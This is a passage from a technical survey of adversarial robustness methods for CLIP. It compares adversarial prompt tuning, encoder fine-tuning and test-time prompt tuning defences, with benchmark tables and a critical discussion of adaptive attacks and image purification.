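CAPT's lead largely disappears at ε = 1/255. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, it is slightly less robust than APT (38.9% against 40.8%), though its clean accuracy is 6 points higher. Yang and colleagues tested only with PGD, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compare against CAPT, so the large gains at 4/255 need an independent check.

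CAPT's loss seems to protect clean accuracy. On cars, with 16 images per class, training on attacked images alone gave 44.4% clean and 36.7% robust accuracy, while the full loss gave 76.1% clean and 35.7% robust accuracy. Prompts can still transfer badly to other datasets. On EuroSAT, the prompts trained on ImageNet lowered robust accuracy from 9.2% to 2.0%.

### AMPT: several prompts, mixed for each image

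Zhao and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the use of a single prompt, which cannot suit every attacked image. AMPT combines $K$ text prompts $V^1,\dots,V^K$ and gives class $c$ the vector

$$w_c(x')=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k(x')\,g(V^k,c),\qquad \rho(x')=\mathrm{softmax}\big(r(f(x'))/\tau_r\big).$$

The router $r$, the small network that weights the prompts, has two layers. For a given image, it uses the same prompt weights for all classes. The temperature $\tau_r$, set to 0.7, controls how unequal these weights can become. During training and testing, the attack uses the gradient through both the router and the prompts.

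Using several prompts improves robustness more than weighting them does. On Caltech101 with 16 images per class, a single prompt reached 56.8% robust accuracy, an equal mixture of prompts 59.2% and the routed mixture 60.1%. Zhao and colleagues write that this test used class-specific prompts, but the single-prompt figures are identical to those for a shared prompt in their main results, so some of the gain may come from switching from a shared prompt to class-specific ones.

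They also prove that learned weights give a lower expected error than equal ones:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k\rho_kR_k\Big]<\mathbb E\Big[\frac1K\sum_kR_k\Big],$$

where $R_k$ is the error of prompt $k$ on the image. The proof shifts weight away from the prompts with the highest error on that image. Doing so requires the correct label, which the router doesn't have at test time. The inequality also concerns an average of separate errors, whereas AMPT averages the class vectors and makes a single prediction. It therefore gives little reason to expect better results on unseen classes.

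In the transfer from Caltech101 to nine other datasets, AMPT averages 18.4% clean and 4.9% robust accuracy, above APT's 14.8% and 3.4% but below the hand-written prompt. About 70% of the gain in robust accuracy over APT comes from EuroSAT, where AMPT has 11.4% clean accuracy, 10.7% under PGD and 10.6% under AutoAttack. A classifier that gave nearly every picture the same label would produce similar figures, because it would be right about 10% of the time on EuroSAT's ten classes and an attack could rarely change its prediction. Without EuroSAT, AMPT's average robust accuracy is 0.5 points higher than APT's.

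### ADAPT: decoy prompts that absorb shortcuts

Chen and colleagues call their method ADAPT, a name that Eskandar and colleagues had already used for a different method. Chen and colleagues attribute overfitting to shortcuts, which are features that separate the training classes but don't help classify others. In their two-dimensional illustration, the base (training) classes are centred at (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), and the new classes at (1.5, −3) and (−1.5, 3). The first coordinate identifies the class for both base and new classes. But the base classes lie further apart along the second coordinate, so adversarial tuning relies mainly on that one, and robust accuracy on the new classes falls to zero.

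ADAPT trains a target prompt for later use and a pool of decoy prompts meant to pick up the shortcuts. Let $w$ be the target's class vectors, $d$ a decoy's and $w^0$ those of the hand-written prompt. A bar denotes the average over classes. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{decoy}}=-\log p_d(y\mid x')+\alpha\cos(d,w^0),$$

$$L_{\text{target}}=-\log p_w(y\mid x')+\beta\,\|w-w^0\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar w,\bar d).$$

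At each training step, PGD attacks the images using the target prompt. The method then picks one of the two decoys at random and updates it to classify the attacked images while moving away from the hand-written vectors. Finally, it updates the target prompt to classify the same images, stay near the hand-written vectors and keep its average vector at right angles to the decoy's. The weights are $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=30$ and $\lambda=0.05$.

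The decoys are needed only in training, so classification is as fast as with APT. Training on ImageNet's base classes took 9.7 hours instead of 5.8 and used more than twice the memory.

Chen and colleagues also tested ADAPT-M, a version with linked prompts in both encoders, as in FAP. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-100, both in per cent and averaged over 11 datasets, with TeCoA's encoder.

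| Prompt | Base, ε = 4/255 | New, ε = 4/255 | Base, ε = 1/255 | New, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.5, 14.6 | 42.2, 16.1 | 54.4, 40.1 | 55.6, 41.6 |
| APT | 58.6, 27.4 | 30.1, 11.0 | 71.5, 55.3 | 44.0, 31.7 |
| ADAPT | 60.0, 27.5 | 39.0, 15.7 | 72.8, 57.9 | 51.0, 38.0 |
| FAP | 58.0, 28.0 | 39.8, 16.2 | 72.4, 57.3 | 56.6, 43.3 |
| ADAPT-M | 56.8, 28.5 | 41.4, 17.8 | 72.2, 56.6 | 61.2, 45.9 |

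ADAPT recovers most of the accuracy that APT loses on new classes, without losing accuracy on the base classes. It still has lower clean and robust accuracy on new classes than the hand-written prompt, at both 1/255 and 4/255. ADAPT-M, which uses prompts in both encoders, does better. At 1/255, it beats the hand-written prompt on new classes by 5.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.3 points of robust accuracy. At 4/255, its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher than the hand-written prompt's, but its clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower.

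Some of the advantage of putting prompts in both encoders may come from shorter training. FAP and ADAPT-M trained for 10 epochs, while APT and ADAPT trained for 200 on every dataset except ImageNet, and long training hurts performance on new classes.

ADAPT-M's lead over the hand-written prompt narrows further under AutoAttack. Chen and colleagues ran this test on ten datasets, leaving out ImageNet, but their averages appear to divide the total by eleven. Dividing by ten instead gives robust accuracy on new classes at 4/255 of 15.2% for ADAPT-M, 14.5% for the hand-written prompt, 13.8% for ADAPT, 13.4% for FAP and 9.4% for APT. They also designed an attack on ADAPT that uses the decoys to choose which wrong classes to target. Averaged over all 11 datasets, it lowered robust accuracy from 15.7% to 13.7% on new classes and from 27.5% to 23.6% on base classes.

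Much of ADAPT's improvement over APT comes from staying near the hand-written vectors. Without the right-angle term, the decoys don't influence the target, and ADAPT still reaches 37.5% clean and 13.2% robust accuracy on new classes at 4/255, which is 7.4 and 2.2 points above APT. The decoys add another 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points of robust accuracy.

### What ADAPT's theorem guarantees

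Chen and colleagues support the design with a theorem about new classes. It assumes that all embeddings have length one and that the embedding space splits into two subspaces at right angles, $\mathcal S$ for meaning and $\mathcal U$ for shortcuts. Each image embedding is then a sum $z=s+u$, with $s$ in $\mathcal S$ and $u$ in $\mathcal U$, and $u$ has length at most $B$. The hand-written class vectors lie entirely in $\mathcal S$. For an image from a new class, attacked or not, they separate the correct class from all the others by a margin $\gamma>0$ with probability at least $1-\zeta$:

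$$\min_{c\neq y}\; s\cdot(w^0_y-w^0_c)\;\ge\;\gamma.$$

Let $\eta_S=\max_c\|w_c-w_c^0\|$ be the furthest that tuning moves any class vector, and let $\eta_U=\max_c\|P_{\mathcal U}w_c\|$ be the largest part of any class vector that lies in the shortcut subspace. The theorem states that if

$$\gamma>2\eta_S+2B\,\eta_U,$$

then the error rate on new classes is at most $\zeta$, however the shortcut part of the images changes.

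The proof divides the score gap between the correct class and a rival into a meaning part and a shortcut part. The meaning part is at least $\gamma-2\eta_S$, because tuning moves each of the two class vectors by at most $\eta_S$. The shortcut part is at least $-2B\eta_U$. If their sum is positive, the correct class scores higher than the rival.

The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee is weak. The hand-written prompt has $\eta_S=\eta_U=0$ and meets the condition automatically, so the theorem can't show that tuning improves on it. Under the same assumptions, the hand-written prompt correctly classifies every image that meets the margin, so $1-\zeta$ cannot exceed its accuracy, which is 16.1% on attacked images of new classes at 4/255. The theorem therefore can't guarantee ADAPT more than 16.1% accuracy in that setting.

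It also gives little support to the decoys. The hand-written vectors have no component in $\mathcal U$, so any shortcut component in a tuned vector must come from tuning, and $\eta_U$ is never larger than $\eta_S$. Keeping the tuned vectors close to the hand-written ones is therefore enough to limit the shortcut component. The right-angle term constrains only the average class vector, and a shift shared by all the class vectors cancels when the classifier compares two classes.

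Chen and colleagues describe the split into meaning and shortcuts as an abstraction. They tested it on the texture dataset DTD by learning a projection that extracts the part of each embedding most useful for the base classes. With the hand-written prompt, the extracted part reached 22.5% clean and 10.7% robust accuracy on new classes, while the remainder reached 30.6% and 15.0%. The whole embedding did better than either part, at 34.3% and 18.5%, so the supposed shortcut part carries information that new classes need.

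### Why the three methods cannot be ranked

CAPT, AMPT and ADAPT all report transfer between datasets for a ViT-B/32 with TeCoA weights, under PGD-100 at ε = 4/255. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over every dataset except the one used for training.

| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Hand-written prompt | APT | The method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPT | ImageNet, 100 images per class | 10 datasets | 32.3, 10.3 | 32.5, 12.1 | 48.7, 19.7 |
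| AMPT | Caltech101, all images | 9 datasets | 27.4, 6.7 | 14.8, 3.4 | 18.4, 4.9 |
| ADAPT | ImageNet, 16 images per class | 10 datasets | 33.0, 10.9 | 31.5, 11.7 | 32.4, 11.7 |
| ADAPT-M | ImageNet, 16 images per class | 10 datasets | 33.0, 10.9 | 31.5, 11.7 | 31.0, 12.1 |

AMPT had a much harder task than the others because it trained on a small dataset. CAPT had six times as many images per class as ADAPT, but this hardly explains its lead, since APT does about equally well in both tests. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested under identical conditions differ too little to matter, and FAP, at 31.5% and 11.9%, falls in the same range. ADAPT's advantage over APT is clear only when training uses a few classes from a single dataset.

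### Fine-tuning the encoder instead

Two methods from 2026 change the image encoder's weights and then use hand-written prompts for every class. Both train at ε = 1/255 on a ViT-B/32.

AdvFLYP, the method from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, applies CLIP's original training loss to one million attacked web images and their captions. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between attacked image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

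$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_je^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_je^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

PGD alters all the images in the batch together to raise this loss, and training lowers it. Two further loss terms keep the embeddings of attacked images, and their matches with the captions, close to those for the clean images and to those from the original CLIP. On 14 datasets not used in training, AdvFLYP averages 55.8% accuracy on clean images and 37.7% under AutoAttack at 1/255. TeCoA, fine-tuned on ImageNet, averages 51.4% and 32.2% in the same tests.

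SAFT comes from *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind AdvPT. It trains on the attack described earlier, which lowers an image's average similarity to several descriptions of its class from a language model. Training then raises that similarity:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(t_y^{m})\big).$$

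Here $t_y^m$ is the $m$-th description of class $y$. SAFT keeps the five descriptions whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name. This removes many of the language model's errors and raises robust accuracy by 1.7 points. After fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAFT averages 55.3% accuracy on clean images from 15 other datasets, 35.4% under PGD-100 and 30.1% under AutoAttack.

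The two papers share 13 test datasets, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives averages over these datasets in per cent, with AutoAttack at ε = 1/255.

| Method | Fine-tuned on | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Tiny-ImageNet | 42.6 | 23.5 |
| SAFT | Tiny-ImageNet | 56.4 | 29.8 |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 54.7 | 34.4 |
| AdvFLYP | One million web images | 59.3 | 40.4 |

AdvFLYP is 10.6 points more robust than SAFT, but the TeCoA baseline is also 10.9 points more robust in AdvFLYP's paper than in SAFT's, probably because of the larger training set. AdvFLYP and SAFT each beat TeCoA in their own papers by about 6 points under AutoAttack.

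Published results also conflict for TGA-ZSR, the earlier method that SAFT's training loss builds on. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports that TGA-ZSR has 37.9% robust accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.07% under AutoAttack, which would be a clear case of misleading gradients. Zhang and colleagues report 28.9% under AutoAttack. The training data differ, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until someone resolves the conflict, SAFT's own AutoAttack result is uncertain.

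Fine-tuned encoders can also overfit to their training data. PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA fine-tuned on ImageNet, beats AdvFLYP on ImageNet by 39.4% to 31.2% under PGD-10 at 1/255, but AdvFLYP is slightly ahead, by 20.6% to 19.7%, on four datasets that show ImageNet-type objects in other styles or settings. Robustness also doesn't carry over well to larger perturbation budgets, as AdvFLYP's average under AutoAttack falls to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

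### What freezing the weights buys and costs

For unseen classes, the encoder matters more than the prompt. Chen and colleagues also tested FARE's encoder, which was trained to keep the embeddings of attacked images close to those of the clean originals. With a hand-written prompt on ten datasets at ε = 4/255, switching from TeCoA's encoder to FARE's raised clean accuracy on unseen classes from 41.9% to 51.8% and robust accuracy from 16.4% to 21.0%. None of the prompts they trained on TeCoA's encoder improved accuracy on unseen classes by nearly as much.

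Prompt tuning improves accuracy most on classes seen in training. With FARE's encoder, ADAPT-M raises clean accuracy on these base classes from 50.7% to 64.1% and robust accuracy from 18.8% to 36.2%. On new classes, it raises robust accuracy to 25.7% but lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

Freezing the weights during prompt tuning makes the change reversible. A user can apply the tuned prompt to base classes, which were seen in training, and the hand-written prompt to new classes, without storing a second encoder. In the tests with TeCoA's encoder, switching prompts this way would work better than using ADAPT's text prompt for both. But the user must know in advance which group an image belongs to, a problem the tests avoid by evaluating base and new classes separately. The robustness that remains after removing the tuned prompt comes from the earlier fine-tuning of the encoder.

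## Tuning the prompt on each test image

A prompt trained on one set of classes often does badly on others, and training it takes labelled images. Test-time prompt tuning avoids both problems by adjusting the prompt separately for each test image, using only that image and the names of the possible classes. The basic method, TPT, dates from 2022 and aims to improve accuracy on unattacked images. Several later methods use the same idea to defend against adversarial attacks.

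### One picture, 64 views

TPT classifies a picture in five steps:

1. It makes altered copies of the picture by random cropping, resizing and flipping. The usual number is 63, which together with the original gives 64 views.
2. CLIP computes the class probabilities for every view with a starting prompt, usually "a photo of a".
3. TPT keeps only the views with the most confident predictions, often the top 10%, because a random crop may have cut out the object.
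4. It takes one gradient step on the prompt vectors to make the average prediction over these views more certain. Both encoders stay frozen.
5. It classifies the original picture with the adjusted prompt, then resets the prompt for the next picture.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. If $\mathcal B$ is the set of selected views and $p^b$ the prediction for view $b$, TPT minimises the entropy of the average prediction, known as the marginal entropy:

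$$H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal B}p^b.$$

Tuning doesn't use the true label, so it makes the prediction more certain whether or not it is right. An attacked image often gets a wrong label with high confidence, so it passes the filter in step 3 and pulls the average towards the wrong class. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested TPT on ViT-B/16 under PGD-100 at ε = 4/255. TPT's robust accuracy on seven datasets was 0.0%, the same as undefended CLIP's.

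### TAPT: a step towards stored statistics

TPT tunes only the text prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, also put prompts in the image encoder. They first train the prompts on attacked ImageNet pictures, with 16 images per class. Tuning on each test picture starts from these prompts and takes one gradient step to lower

$$L_{\text{entropy}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}},\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

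The first term is TPT's marginal entropy over the most confident 10% of 64 views. The other two compare the features of these views with statistics stored in advance:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\big\|\mu_l-\mu_l^{\text{adv}}\big\|_1+\big\|\sigma_l^2-(\sigma_l^{\text{adv}})^2\big\|_1\Big).$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the mean and variance of the features at layer $l$ over the selected views, and the $\ell_1$ norm sums the absolute differences. Wang and colleagues compute the stored values once, on ImageNet, using prompts trained on attacked images. The term $L_{\text{clean}}$ has the same form, but its stored values are computed using prompts trained in the ordinary way.

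If an attack has pushed the features away from typical values, these terms pull them back. They can't indicate the right class, because the stored values are averages over all of ImageNet. The stored values are also only a rough target, because a few crops of one picture normally vary much less than a whole dataset.

The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent over 11 datasets, under AutoAttack at ε = 1/255. The fixed prompts are the ones trained on ImageNet, used without the test-time step.

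| Prompts | ViT-B/16, fixed | ViT-B/16, TAPT | ViT-B/32, fixed | ViT-B/32, TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 16.3 | 48.9 | 10.5 | 44.6 |
| Both encoders, linked | 15.6 | 41.5 | 11.1 | 42.5 |
| Both encoders, independent | 17.2 | 53.8 | 11.0 | 49.0 |

Training uses only one of the 11 datasets, so TAPT seems to solve much of fixed prompts' transfer problem. Clean accuracy on ViT-B/16 also rises, by about 10 points on average with image-only or independent prompts and by 0.8 points with linked ones. But Wang and colleagues compare TAPT only with fixed prompts and undefended CLIP, so their results don't separate the effect of tuning the prompts from that of using 64 views.

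The tuning adds between 0.10 and 0.17 seconds per picture on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Resetting the prompt is essential. When Wang and colleagues reset it after each picture, robust accuracy was 49.9% on ImageNet and 47.9% on the other ten datasets. Resetting it after every 32 pictures changed these figures to 51.6% and 44.5%, and never resetting it reduced them to 0.5% and 3.8%. Wang and colleagues recommend a reset after every picture, partly because an attacker could otherwise submit pictures that spoil the prompt for later ones.

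### R-TPT: entropy per view and a weighted vote

Sheng and colleagues keep the prompt in the text encoder and change the objective. They split the marginal entropy into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal B}H(p^b)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal B}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^b,\bar p).$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the predictions for the individual views, and the second is how much those predictions differ from their average. R-TPT minimises only the first part.

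Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has two selected views. CLIP gives the original a 99% probability of being a dog, and it gives a crop 60% for cat and 40% for dog. The average is about 70% for dog, so lowering the marginal entropy pushes the crop's prediction towards dog. Lowering the entropy of each view separately pushes the crop's prediction towards cat. It hardly affects the original, whose prediction is already almost certain. (In practice the effects mix, because all views share one prompt.)

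R-TPT also changes how the model reaches its final answer. TPT classifies the original picture, whereas R-TPT takes a weighted average of the predictions for all the views. The weights depend on a reliability score,

$$r_i=\frac1K\sum_{k\in\mathcal N_i}\cos(f_i,f_k),$$

where $f_i$ is the embedding of view $i$ and $\mathcal N_i$ contains the $K$ views with the most similar embeddings. A softmax turns the scores into weights. An attacked original usually lies far from its own crops, so it gets a weight close to zero. (The published formula probably leaves out a scaling factor. Cosines differ by at most 2, so a plain softmax would make the largest weight at most about seven times the smallest.)

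The next table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over seven of the eight datasets that Sheng and colleagues tested. The averages exclude the aircraft dataset because its reported robust accuracy is identical to its clean accuracy in every row, apparently by mistake. ResNet-50 is a convolutional version of CLIP's image encoder.

| Method | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, PGD-7, ε = 1/255 | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, PGD-100, ε = 4/255 |
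|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 58.5 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| TPT | 60.6 | 1.7 | 67.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain average over all views | 55.5 | 44.8 | 63.4 | 35.2 |
| R-TPT | 58.9 | 49.9 | 66.4 | 43.7 |

Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from its weighted vote over views of the image, which requires no prompt tuning. When Sheng and colleagues tested the vote without tuning on ResNet-50, it reached 44.3% robust accuracy and 51.6% clean accuracy, averaged over all eight datasets. Tuning raised these only to 45.8% and 53.7%. Their explanation is that tuning moves the class boundaries only slightly.

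Another group also found that R-TPT makes CLIP more robust. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), R-TPT classified 60.0% of attacked ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.6% for undefended CLIP.

R-TPT needs no training, but it takes longer to classify each picture. On UCF101, it took 0.58 seconds per picture with 64 views, 0.28 with 32 and 0.20 with 16, while robust accuracy fell only slightly, from 41.0% to 40.8% and 40.0%. Training an APT prompt on the same dataset, with four images per class and an encoder already fine-tuned with TeCoA, took 208 seconds. In that time, R-TPT can classify about 360 pictures with 64 views, or about 1,040 with 16.

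R-TPT helps less when the encoder is already robust. On TeCoA's ViT-B/32, it raised robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 13.1% to 21.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 33.4% to 30.9%. On the standard ViT-B/32, it reached 36.6% robust accuracy. These averages include the faulty aircraft figures. Sheng and colleagues say R-TPT helps less because TeCoA's lower clean accuracy limits what any later step can recover, and because attacks computed on a robust encoder are harder to undo.

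An appendix to the same paper reports a robust accuracy of 32.2% for TeCoA at the same ε, instead of 13.1%. The encoder appears to be the same, since its clean accuracy is identical on every dataset. The robust accuracy is probably higher because the appendix uses images attacked on standard CLIP, and these attacks transfer poorly to TeCoA. In that comparison, R-TPT's robust accuracy of 36.6% is below FARE's 40.3%, although R-TPT's clean accuracy is 15 points higher.

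### What the 2026 methods change

Three methods presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 keep the general procedure but create, weight or compare the views differently. The table shows the robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent, that each method's own paper reports.

| Method | Test | Plain average over views | R-TPT | The method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-TPT | ViT-B/16, ε = 4/255, 8 datasets, 64 views | 31.9 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
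| SS-TPT | ResNet-50, ε = 1/255, 10 datasets, 16 views | 34.2 | 40.4 | 46.8 |
| RITA | ViT-B/16, ε = 1/255, 8 datasets, 64 views | 51.6 | 50.5 | 52.7 |

Hai, Wang and Wei (2026) introduce A-TPT in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*. They point out that random alterations can destroy the small details that distinguish one dog breed or car model from another. A-TPT therefore uses the encoder's attention to estimate which parts of the image matter most for the prediction, and alters those parts less than the rest.

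Standard attention maps break up into scattered peaks when the image is attacked, so Hai and colleagues changed how the gradient enters the calculation. The final vote also uses the maps, giving less weight to views whose attention jumps a lot between neighbouring patches because they are assumed to show mainly background or damage. Without the improved maps, the gentler alterations and new weights add only half a point to the baseline robust accuracy of 31.8%. With them, robust accuracy reaches 41.6% with the gentler alterations alone, 38.1% with the new weights alone, and 45.7% with both.

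Computing the attention maps is slow. Using 16 views instead of 64 cut A-TPT's time per image on Pets from 2.71 seconds to 0.53, while robust accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 69.8%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, A-TPT is only half a point ahead of R-TPT (48.2% against 47.7%), so focusing on detail helps mainly with closely related classes.

*SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) aims to work with fewer views. It gives each view two scores. Stability is high if a slight further change, such as blur or noise, barely alters the prediction. Suitability is high if the view's embedding lies close to those of the other views. The combined score determines each view's weight in the final vote. SS-TPT also uses this score to restore a modified form of the consistency term that R-TPT dropped. Tuning pulls each view's prediction towards a weighted average of the others, in which unreliable views count for little.

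The weighted vote again accounts for most of the gain, raising robust accuracy from 40.8% to 45.5% on its own. Adding the consistency term brings it to 46.8%. On Caltech101, SS-TPT with 15 altered copies reached 81.0% in 0.74 seconds per picture, while R-TPT with 63 copies reached 79.8% in 1.67 seconds. The 1.67 seconds is almost three times as long as Sheng and colleagues measured for R-TPT, so the times are comparable only within a paper.

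The two papers also differ on how many views R-TPT needs. Kim and Um found that R-TPT lost over 10 points on Caltech101 when they cut the views from 63 to 15, whereas Sheng and colleagues found that it lost one point on UCF101 with nearly the same cut. The two papers use different encoders, and Kim and Um tune on only three selected views. If R-TPT needs only 16 views, SS-TPT's advantage is smaller than it appears.

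RITA, from Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, uses four learned prompts for each class and compares the whole set of views with them. The comparison relies on optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. With view embeddings $x_n$ and prompt embeddings $z_m$ for one class, the cost is

$$\min_{T}\;\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}\big(1-\cos(x_n,z_m)\big)-\lambda h(T).$$

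$T_{nm}$ is the amount of view $n$ matched to prompt $m$. The small term $\lambda h(T)$, where $h$ is the entropy of the matching, makes the problem easier to solve. RITA chooses the class with the lowest cost. It also stores confidently classified views from earlier test images, with their predicted labels, and adds a second cost for matching the current views to the stored ones.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this matching reduces the influence of badly damaged views. But they require every view to contribute the same total amount, $1/64$, so the matching can't exclude a damaged one. This may explain why RITA beats plain averaging by only 1.1 points. Plain averaging also beats R-TPT in this test, unlike in Sheng and colleagues' results. RITA takes 1.76 seconds per image, about as long as R-TPT in the same comparison.

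RITA also improves clean accuracy by less than its paper suggests. The paper gives undefended CLIP on ViT-B/16 an average clean accuracy of 53.2%, but its figures are identical, on every dataset, to those Sheng and colleagues report for ResNet-50. For ViT-B/16, Sheng and colleagues report an average of 61.4%, less than a point below RITA's 62.0%.

RITA combines well with fine-tuned encoders. At ε = 1/255 on the same eight datasets, it raises robust accuracy from 23.8% to 31.7% with TeCoA and from 23.3% to 41.0% with FARE. Plain averaging does nearly as well, at 30.9% and 39.9%. Because RITA stores earlier views, one user's pictures can affect the labels of another's. Wang and colleagues reset the prompt to avoid this risk.

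### Attacks that ignore the defence

Almost all of these results come from attacks on CLIP before it adapts to the test image. Sheng and colleagues argue that this is realistic because attackers work with public models and don't know which algorithm the victim uses. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which describes another test-time defence, makes the same assumption. Carlini and colleagues' guidelines, however, recommend testing against an attacker who knows the defence.

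The difference matters especially for defences that use many views. An attack on plain CLIP fits its changes to the exact position of every pixel, and cropping or resizing the image disturbs that fit. Zhu and colleagues base RITA on the observation that the damage partly disappears in altered views. But these attacks were made without accounting for such alterations, so the observation may not hold for an attacker who expects them.

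TAPT's results suggest that neither PGD-100 nor AutoAttack takes the tuning into account. On Flowers, with linked prompts on ViT-B/16, the fixed prompts score 23.4% under PGD-100 and 16.0% under AutoAttack, while TAPT scores 39.3% and 40.0%. AutoAttack is therefore clearly the stronger attack on the fixed prompts but has no advantage against TAPT. The TAPT paper also introduces an attack on the alignment terms together with CLIP's usual loss. This is closer to an adaptive attack, though it leaves out the entropy term that also drives the tuning.

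Kim and Um also attacked SS-TPT's final prediction, computing gradients through the whole procedure and using approximations where a step has no usable gradient. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on ResNet-50 with 15 altered copies per image. The ordinary attack is PGD-7 at ε = 1/255 on CLIP before tuning.

| Method | Caltech101, ordinary attack | Caltech101, attack on SS-TPT | DTD, ordinary attack | DTD, attack on SS-TPT |
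|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over views | 67.9 | 66.9 | 25.8 | 20.0 |
| R-TPT | 69.3 | 66.2 | 27.1 | 18.9 |
| SS-TPT | 81.0 | 69.3 | 34.6 | 22.1 |

SS-TPT loses about 12 points of robust accuracy on each dataset, more than a third of its total on DTD, and most of its lead disappears. It still does far better than undefended CLIP, which scores 5.2% on Caltech101 and 2.1% on DTD under the ordinary attack.

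The other two rows probably overstate how accurate those methods would be under an attack designed for them. TTC, a defence from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) that alters only the image, scored higher under the new attack than under the ordinary one on both datasets. An attack designed for TTC should lower its accuracy at least as much as one that ignores it, so Kim and Um seem to have tailored the new attack to SS-TPT alone. In Liu and colleagues' adaptive test, R-TPT scored lower on Caltech101, at roughly 58%, and scored about 17% on DTD.

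*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, another ICML 2026 paper, reports more broadly that six recent test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks and that their published results substantially overestimate their robustness. According to the paper, each defence depends on a measurement that must reliably separate clean pictures from attacked ones, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's original prediction. An attacker who knows about the measurement can try to produce attacked pictures on which it gives the wrong signal.

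The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD, exploits this weakness. It doesn't require the full gradient through the defence, so a defender can't rely on that gradient taking a lot of computation. It can also strengthen existing attacks. On 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD "markedly" reduced the robustness of a range of test-time defences. The abstract doesn't give the size of the drop or the names of the six defences, so we can't use it to correct any particular score.

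The objection nevertheless applies to the design of several methods described here. To decide how much the attacked original counts in the vote, R-TPT measures the similarity between views, SS-TPT measures stability and similarity, and A-TPT measures how fragmented the attention is. Kim and Um acknowledge that several damaged views could receive high scores if they lie close together and give consistent predictions. They call such cases rare, but cases that are rare under ordinary attacks may not be rare when an attacker tries to cause them. Hai and colleagues also concede that A-TPT is "not entirely immune to adversarial attacks".

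Newer defences still depend on measurements of this kind. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), for example, decides whether to correct an image by measuring how far its embedding drifts under added noise and how unstable its prediction is. A plain average over views has no such measurement for an attacker to manipulate, but it is still vulnerable to attacks that survive the alterations. It also does not use a learned prompt.

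## Combining learned prompts with image-processing defences

Cropping and resizing a picture protects CLIP from many ordinary attacks, even with a hand-written prompt. A defender can process each picture this way before classifying it with a prompt tuned in advance. AdvPT, the text prompt tuned on stored embeddings of attacked images, has its best published results when combined with such processing. Random rescaling raises its average accuracy on ViT-B/16 under PGD-40 at ε = 16/255 from 37.0% to 74.5%.

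### How the parts fit together

Each image goes through the processing step and then the frozen image encoder, and CLIP compares the resulting embedding with the class vectors from the tuned prompt. Neither part needs retraining to work with the other. Zhang and colleagues used their AdvPT prompts without further tuning on processed images. The prompt adds no time per image, so all the extra time at test time comes from the processing.

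Whether a learned prompt and image processing help each other depends on how much adversarial damage the processing leaves. If it nearly restores the clean image's embedding, accuracy depends mainly on how well the prompt classifies clean images. If much of the damage remains, the prompt's robustness also matters.

### How rescaling, super-resolution and DiffPure weaken an attack

Random rescaling resizes the picture by a random amount, making each new pixel a weighted average of neighbouring old ones. Changes in opposite directions therefore partly cancel. If the attacker raised one pixel by 16 levels and lowered its neighbour by 16, the change halfway between them is zero. Two neighbours that were both raised by 16 keep the full change, so rescaling removes fine patterns better than broad ones. Rescaling also shifts the attack relative to the patches of a vision transformer. Enlarging a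 picture 224 pixels wide by 5% moves its right edge by 11 pixels, which is most of the width of a patch in ViT-B/16.

A super-resolution network turns a small or blurred picture into a larger, sharper one. It learns from natural photographs what fine detail usually looks like. As a defence, it is meant to replace the attacker's pattern with such detail, usually after a filter has smoothed the picture. However, the network may sharpen some of the attack as if it were real detail.

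DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. It first adds random noise to the attacked picture and then runs the model to remove it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, write the first stage as

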